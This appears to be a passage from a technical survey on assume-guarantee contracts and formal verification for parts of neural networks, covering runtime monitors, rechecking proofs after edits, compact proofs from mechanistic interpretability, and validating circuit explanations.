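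Checking that a specification covers every input will not reveal a case whose guarantee is false. For example, a mode for the years 1000 to 1999 would have covered all of the line-width head's inputs, but its guarantee would have been false for years after 1986. Only testing the guarantee or trying to prove it can reveal such an error.

One could also split the head instead of its inputs. *Beyond Components* treats attention heads and MLP layers as made up of separate directions, each with its own function. Each direction could then have its own contract, but this would remove the need for modes only if each direction kept the same function across contexts.

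Mao and colleagues prove that dividing the inputs into suitable convex regions and treating each region separately makes their joint methods exact. The proof for P, N and B used such a division on a small scale, with one case for r below 1 and another for r above 1.

### Which activations an assumption should cover

An assumption can cover every vector a component could receive, or only those that arise in practice. Cheng and colleagues considered the options for the driving network, starting their proofs at a layer near the output.

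Allowing any values at that layer is safe but proves little. If one allows every possible image instead, the counterexamples tend to be pictures without texture, which no camera on a road would record. One can also compute a region that is certain to contain everything the earlier layers can produce, but it may be too large to be useful. In practice, they used a region around the values seen on the training data, with a monitor that raises a warning if the network's values leave it. The proof therefore holds only while the monitor raises no warning. Under that condition, they could prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right, but not that it never suggests driving straight on, and they suspected that the cause was the network itself.

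For a language model, the training data seem too narrow a basis for a guarantee, since users can type anything, including text designed to mislead the model. An assumption should therefore cover whatever some text could produce. It need not cover ablated networks, because no text removes a head. If r were 2 on every possible text, the contract "B adds nothing" would be enough for the invented network, and the backup behavior could be ignored. Such a contract isn't enough for real backup heads, because some of them move names on ordinary text, and nobody has proved that the name movers' output stays above a given level on all texts.

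The distinction matters most when people are finding their rules, which they usually do by intervening on the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions put networks into states that natural inputs don't produce. Its simplest proof concerns vectors of two numbers that fill a circle of radius R. Combining the first coordinate of the circle's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its top point gives a point R√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Mixing coordinates in this way can produce points outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. Separate ranges for each number describe exactly such a box, so if the natural states form any other shape, the ranges include combinations that never occur.

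An intervention that takes a network outside its natural range can produce a false explanation. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units that sorts inputs into classes A and B. When they add the average difference between the classes to a B input, the network switches its answer to A. An experimenter would take this as confirmation that the network uses that difference. But for one of the two kinds of B input, the switch depends entirely on the third unit, which is inactive on every natural input of either class. A contract stating that this unit writes nothing would be true for all natural inputs, but the experiment would appear to refute it.

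An intervention can also look harmless in some contexts but produce unnatural behavior in others. In an extended version of the network, the altered state gives answer A when a number from elsewhere in the context is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, it gives a third answer, C, which no natural state would give in that range. Finding all such effects would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible. They recommend reporting how far an intervention departs from natural states and testing it in varied contexts. They also note that some departures are harmless, for example when later layers ignore the direction in which the state has moved.

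A rule found by ablation is therefore only a hypothesis about natural inputs until someone tests it on them. Zero ablation, for example, can fall outside the range in which Ahmad and colleagues found roughly linear responses, and its results are then little evidence of whether responses are linear within that range.

*Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) combines proofs before deployment with checks while the software runs. It finds that the checks cannot catch every violation, because a program often cannot observe the condition its contract assumes. In a language model, a monitor can check an assumption about the vector a head reads by inspecting that vector directly, but it would have no such direct check for an assumption about what the text means.

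### What needs rechecking after an edit

All of this assumes frozen weights. Editing a component changes its function, so its contract needs checking again, but we hope the other components' contracts do not.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, show how this works for a network of plain layers. The original proof records a set of possible values after each layer. Every layer maps the set before it into the set after it, and the last set contains only safe outputs. After fine-tuning, the safety proof still holds if each altered layer maps its old input set into its old output set. Each layer can be checked independently, so the checks can run in parallel. In experiments with a model car at one-tenth scale, reusing earlier results cut the time for a new proof to as little as 0.16% of the original time.

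The same approach works when the network stays the same but has to handle a wider range of inputs. In one of the paper's examples, the old proof requires a neuron's value to stay between 0 and 12. After the input range is widened slightly, a quick estimate puts the neuron's upper limit at 12.4, too high for the proof to apply. An exact calculation over two layers gives 6.2, so the old proof still applies.

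In the invented network, any edit to P that keeps r between 0 and 2, including pruning P altogether, preserves the bound of 0.5, and nobody needs to recheck N or B. Editing N to cancel all of r doesn't affect B's contract, but the proof for the whole network fails and the intact network's output drops to 0.

How much must be rechecked after an edit depends on how broad the original assumptions were. The contract "B adds nothing, provided that r is 2" is easy to state, but it no longer applies if someone weakens P. A rule for B that covers the whole range of r from 0 to 2 takes more work to establish, but it still holds after the edit. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a similar trade-off for weights. A proof that covers an interval of values for each weight remains valid while the weights stay inside their intervals. Wider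 intervals allow larger updates, but the bounds become looser and may no longer prove the property.

Edits to the end of a network are the easiest to handle, because little or nothing comes after them. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) derives a formal limit on how far the last layer can change before an earlier proof needs replacing. It relies on experiments for changes elsewhere, because their effects on later layers are much harder to describe.

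After a network is edited, role descriptions and claims of importance need rechecking even for components that were not changed. In the intact network, removing either B or P alone does not reduce the output. An engineer who tested each removal separately and then pruned both would be left with an output of 0. The same caution applies to compression, because a head that is safe to remove may not be safe to weaken, as the middle row of the first table shows.

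Retraining is the hardest case, because it can change every function at once. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), researchers pruned the concept of location names from DistilBERT, a small language model, and then retrained it. Before the pruning, the neurons most strongly tied to that concept were in the later layers. After retraining, neurons in earlier layers had come to represent it. Anyone who had labelled the model's neurons beforehand would have to recheck the labels throughout the network. They would also have to recheck any contracts whose proofs didn't allow for weight changes that large.

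## Proofs and contracts for parts of neural networks in practice

Most practical work on contracts for neural networks treats a whole network as one component of a larger machine, such as a car or a plane. Some studies split a network between two layers, and a few examine mechanisms inside very small transformers.

### A whole network as one component

Păsăreanu and colleagues give the example of a car whose camera sends images to a network that classifies traffic lights. The car must stop within 3 seconds of a light turning red. Two contracts would prove this. The contract for the brakes and vehicle is that the car stops within 3 seconds whenever the network outputs "red", and the contract for the network is that it outputs "red" whenever the light is red.

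Engineers can check the first contract with standard tools. The second is hard even to write down, because nobody has a formula for which images show a red light. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose replacing it with many small contracts. They group known inputs that are close together and share a label, and find the centre c and radius r of each group. A verification program then tries to prove that every possible input x in the region gets the same label:

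if |x − c| < r, then label(x) = label(c).

They tested this on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network reads five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and recommends one of five actions. The researchers found 125 input regions where they could prove that the network always gives the right advice, and 52 where they could prove that it never gives one particular kind of wrong advice. The second guarantee can be enough when the other mistakes are safe, such as a car classifying a green light as yellow. The proofs don't cover inputs outside these regions, so the system would need a monitor that detects such inputs and takes a fail-safe action.

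Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, work in the opposite direction. They start from the rest of the system and compute what the network has to do. Their example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that looks at camera images of a taxiway and estimates a plane's distance from the centre line and its heading. A controller steers using these estimates. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it. The method has four steps:

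1. Divide distance and heading into ranges. With three ranges each, the network has nine possible outputs.
2. Model the controller and the plane's motion as a finite set of states, and allow the network to output anything at any time.
3. Mark the states that break a safety rule, then work backwards to mark those from which no output of the network could prevent a violation.
4. Keep the sequences of outputs that never lead to a marked state. They form the weakest assumption that makes the plane safe.

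This assumption was much smaller than the system it came from. With nine possible outputs, the controller and plane had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 303 possible outputs, the controller and plane had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. The computation does not require looking inside the network, and it took 82 seconds in the larger case.

The assumption also allows harmless mistakes. When the plane is well to the right of the line and heading further right, any of the three estimates, out of nine, that make the controller turn left is acceptable. One of these wrongly places the plane near the centre line.

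This establishes only the first line of the assume-guarantee rule. The second line requires a proof that the network meets the assumption, which the researchers consider infeasible because the network is large and cameras and changing light are hard to model. Safety therefore depends on a monitor they propose, which aborts the run when the network's outputs violate the assumption. The monitor has no access to the plane's true position, so it rejects some safe sequences. Based on the network's errors on 11,108 images, the probability of an abort approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

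*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) makes the two halves of such a proof easier to connect. The user writes the network's specification once, in a language called Vehicle, and software translates it into a training objective, a query for a network verifier, and code for a theorem prover that handles the rest of the system. The network verifier still has to analyze the entire network.

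### Splitting a proof between layers

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, divide the network itself. They study ReLU networks, in which a neuron is "on" if its output is above zero and "off" if its output is exactly zero. A layer pattern σ specifies which neurons in one layer are on and which are off. To prove that every input satisfying A leads to an output satisfying B, one proves two smaller statements:

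1. Every input that satisfies A produces the pattern σ.
2. Whenever σ occurs, the output satisfies B.

The first concerns only the layers up to the pattern, and the second only the layers after it. A small network from the paper shows how this works. It has inputs x₁ and x₂, and its first layer computes

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂).

The second layer computes

c = max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b) and d = max(0, −0.5a + 0.1b),

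and the network chooses class 1 if c − d is greater than d − c. Let σ be "c is on and d is off". If σ holds, c − d is positive and d − c is negative, so the network chooses class 1. This proves the second statement without reference to the inputs. For the first, let A be "x₁ is greater than x₂, and their sum is at most zero". Then a is positive and b is zero, so c = 0.5a is on and d is off. Anyone who later wants to prove the same output for a different set of inputs can reuse the second statement.

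Gopinath and colleagues found candidate patterns by recording which neurons were on for many inputs and fitting a decision tree to the results, then tried to prove them. They tested this on one ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, using a pattern in the fifth layer.

| Property | Direct proof | Proof with the layer pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | Unfinished after 12 hours | 1 hour, then parallel jobs of up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
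| 3 | 5 hours | 6 minutes, then parallel jobs of up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

The gain is real for property 1, but the proof succeeded only once the pattern specified 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, so the pattern barely summarized the layer. For properties 2 and 3, no single pattern covered all the inputs. The researchers used the pattern to divide the inputs into cases and proved each case through the whole network. The times for those cases are for the longest of many parallel jobs, so they do not show how much total computation the method saved.

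One could cut a transformer in the same way, because later layers depend on earlier ones only through the residual stream. Compensation between two components on the same side of the cut would not be a problem, since one contract covers both. But each half would contain many heads and MLP layers, and the contract would have to describe a stream of hundreds or thousands of numbers at every token position. A related tool, *Prophecy* (2025), infers properties from neuron activations. It has had an initial trial on vision-language models, and work on large language models is planned.

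### How understanding shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a model's mechanism to prove how accurate the model is. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head, and no MLP layer or normalisation. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

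The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Its attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number. The rest of the model contributes very little.

A brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the model on each of the 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. Roughly, if no single smaller number can outweigh the largest one, no mixture of smaller numbers can either. It is then enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), of which there are at most about a million. A still shorter proof also uses the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size, so it can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case within it.

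| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Smaller numbers grouped | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation in which the unexplained parts of the model take the values that reduce accuracy the most. The real model is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the ablated one, but if the explanation is poor, the ablation can reduce accuracy a great deal.

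The last row of the table shows that a proof can give a weak bound when it ignores how two quantities depend on each other. Suppose a model's margin is f + g, where f = 10y and g = −10y + z, with y either 0 or 1 and z either −1 or 1. The margin equals z, so it is never below −1. But the lowest values of f and g taken separately are 0 and −11, so adding them proves only a bound of −11. Separate ranges for P, N and B gave a weak bound for the same reason. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by averaging g over z and moving that average, −10y, into f. The first term becomes 0 and the second becomes z, which gives the exact bound of −1.

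They could not find such a remedy for all the unexplained errors. The scores that determine where the head attends come from multiplying several matrices. The product has one dominant part, about 620 times as large as the next, so ignoring the rest introduces only a small error. To save the time of multiplying the full matrices, they tried simplifying each matrix first, but then they had to allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer established anything useful.

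Errors of this kind could build up much faster in a deep network. If each of 50 steps might enlarge an error by 10%, a worst-case proof has to allow for about 117-fold growth, even if increases and decreases nearly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that why such errors stay small often has no short explanation, and they suggest arguments about typical cases instead of worst-case proofs. Layers that correct each other might help keep errors small, but a proof could use this only with a reliable lower bound on the correction.

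Bounds were generally tighter for models whose dominant part was larger relative to the rest, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, with a tight bound indicating accuracy and a short proof indicating simplicity.

This is probably the closest any of these studies comes to a contract for an attention head, but here the head is almost the entire model. The model has 8,320 weights, far fewer than a single head in GPT-2 small. It also has no later components that could compensate for the head.

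### Combining explanations of separate steps

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, ask when explanations of a model's separate steps add up to an explanation of the model. They divide the model into consecutive steps and write a readable program with the same number of steps. One set of functions translates the model's activations into the program's terms, and another translates back. The program must then pass four tests, each on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

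- **Component equivalence:** given the actual input to a step, the program's version of that step predicts its actual output.
- **Prefix equivalence:** the program, run from the beginning up to a given step, predicts the model's state there.
- **Component replaceability:** replacing one step with the program's version leaves the model's answer unchanged.
- **Prefix replaceability:** replacing all steps up to a given point leaves the answer unchanged.

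The component tests do not guarantee the prefix tests with the same ε, because errors can add up. If each of 50 steps is wrong on a different 1% of inputs, the whole program may be wrong on half of all inputs. With 100 such steps, the component results alone guarantee nothing. The ordinary assume-guarantee rule avoids this problem because its guarantees have no exceptions, but the best descriptions of real components have some, as copy suppression shows. Combining many of these descriptions therefore requires either very low error rates or a direct check of the combination.

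Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with five attention heads in total to decide whether a logical formula can be true, and it was right 99.76% of the time. Each formula has ten clauses of the form "this or that", built from up to five true-or-false variables. The researchers concluded that the first layer collects the two parts of each clause, and that 34 neurons in the second layer's MLP then test the formula with different combinations of true and false. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the model answers that the formula can be true.

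The researchers' description of the first layer matched the model on every test formula. For the 34 neurons, they wrote a simpler description and a more detailed one. The simpler one was wrong about which neurons were active on up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the detailed one. However, when the researchers replaced the model's steps with these descriptions, the simpler one changed the answer on at most 0.3% of formulas and the detailed one on at most 1.3%. A test based only on answers would therefore have given a better score to the description that was less accurate about the neurons.

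The results also depend on which internal differences count. Palumbo and colleagues checked an earlier explanation of a transformer that adds numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113. The explanation passed perfectly when they treated internal states as equal if they had the same later effects. When they compared the values in the second step after rounding to one decimal place, the error rate was 100%. Agreement on later effects may be enough for verification, but it makes the description of one step depend on the steps that follow.

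All these error rates are the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals estimated from samples. They aren't proofs, and they give little information about unusual inputs or the model after an ablation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) offers a more abstract framework based on category theory, in which the way an explanation divides a model into parts must be consistent with the model's observed behaviour.

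### Circuits with provable guarantees

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that a circuit's outputs differ from the full network's by no more than a set amount over a continuous range of inputs. The method connects a copy of the circuit and the full network to the same input and uses a verifier to check this bound. A search removes components one at a time and keeps each removal only if the check still succeeds.

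The experiments use small image networks, whose components are individual neurons in one case and image filters in the others. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search but checked agreement only on sample images. The table shows how many of the circuits this comparison search found stayed close to the network throughout a small region around the images.

| Image set | Sample-based circuits that held | Their average size | Average size of proved circuits | Average time for a proved circuit |
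|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Taxiways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits had only a few more components than those found by sample-based searches, but finding them took thousands of times longer. The sample-based searches averaged less than a third of a second.

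With the same approach, the verifier can allow the removed components any combination of values that they take on some input in the region, instead of setting them to zero or to an average. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation remained faithful under this stricter test. These networks are very different from language models, but the result is another reason to distrust conclusions based on one kind of ablation.

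The paper also proves that the search avoids the problem described earlier, where no single component can be removed but several can be removed together, if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. This holds if the verifier tests ablation values from at least the whole input region and the components can take any combination of their individually possible values. Compensation makes the second condition hard to satisfy, because a later component's output depends on what earlier ones have written. One could test all combinations anyway, but many of them never occur in the network.

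*Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a circuit-search method that is guaranteed to return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the examples used in the search. This makes the result more stable, but it doesn't guarantee what the circuit computes.

None of these studies proves a contract for a single attention head or MLP layer in a large language model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models. The weight tests of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small come closer in that they cover the model's whole vocabulary, but they use simplified inputs instead of real residual streams.

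### Whether decomposition saves work in ordinary software

Splitting a system into parts doesn't always make verification easier, even for conventional programs. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) used assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems and found that its success depended critically on building suitable abstraction modules, which are simplified versions of parts of the system.

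In *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke tested whether systems are easier to verify in parts. For a set of systems and properties, they tried every way of dividing each system in two and generated the assumptions automatically. They used two verification programs and made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks. The divided approach verified a larger system than checking everything at once in only a few cases, and then the system was only a few sizes larger. They called the results discouraging. The test was demanding because an algorithm had to choose the assumptions, but anyone hoping to verify a network with millions of components would probably have to rely on one too.

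More recent work is more encouraging. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) look for inductive invariants, which are formulas that are true at the start, stay true after every possible step and imply that the system is safe. A formula for a whole system has to stay true after every step by any part. Dardik and Kang instead give each part its own contract and its own formula, which only has to stay true after that part's steps. Together, the formulas prove the whole system safe. With some human help, this approach worked on an industrial protocol used at the database company MongoDB that no existing automatic method for finding such formulas could handle.

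Their introductory example is a protocol that makes several databases agree on whether to save a change. They split it into the databases and a manager, which interact through three kinds of action: prepare, commit and abort. Each part's contract can therefore be short. The heads and MLP layers of a transformer are not limited to such a small set of interactions.
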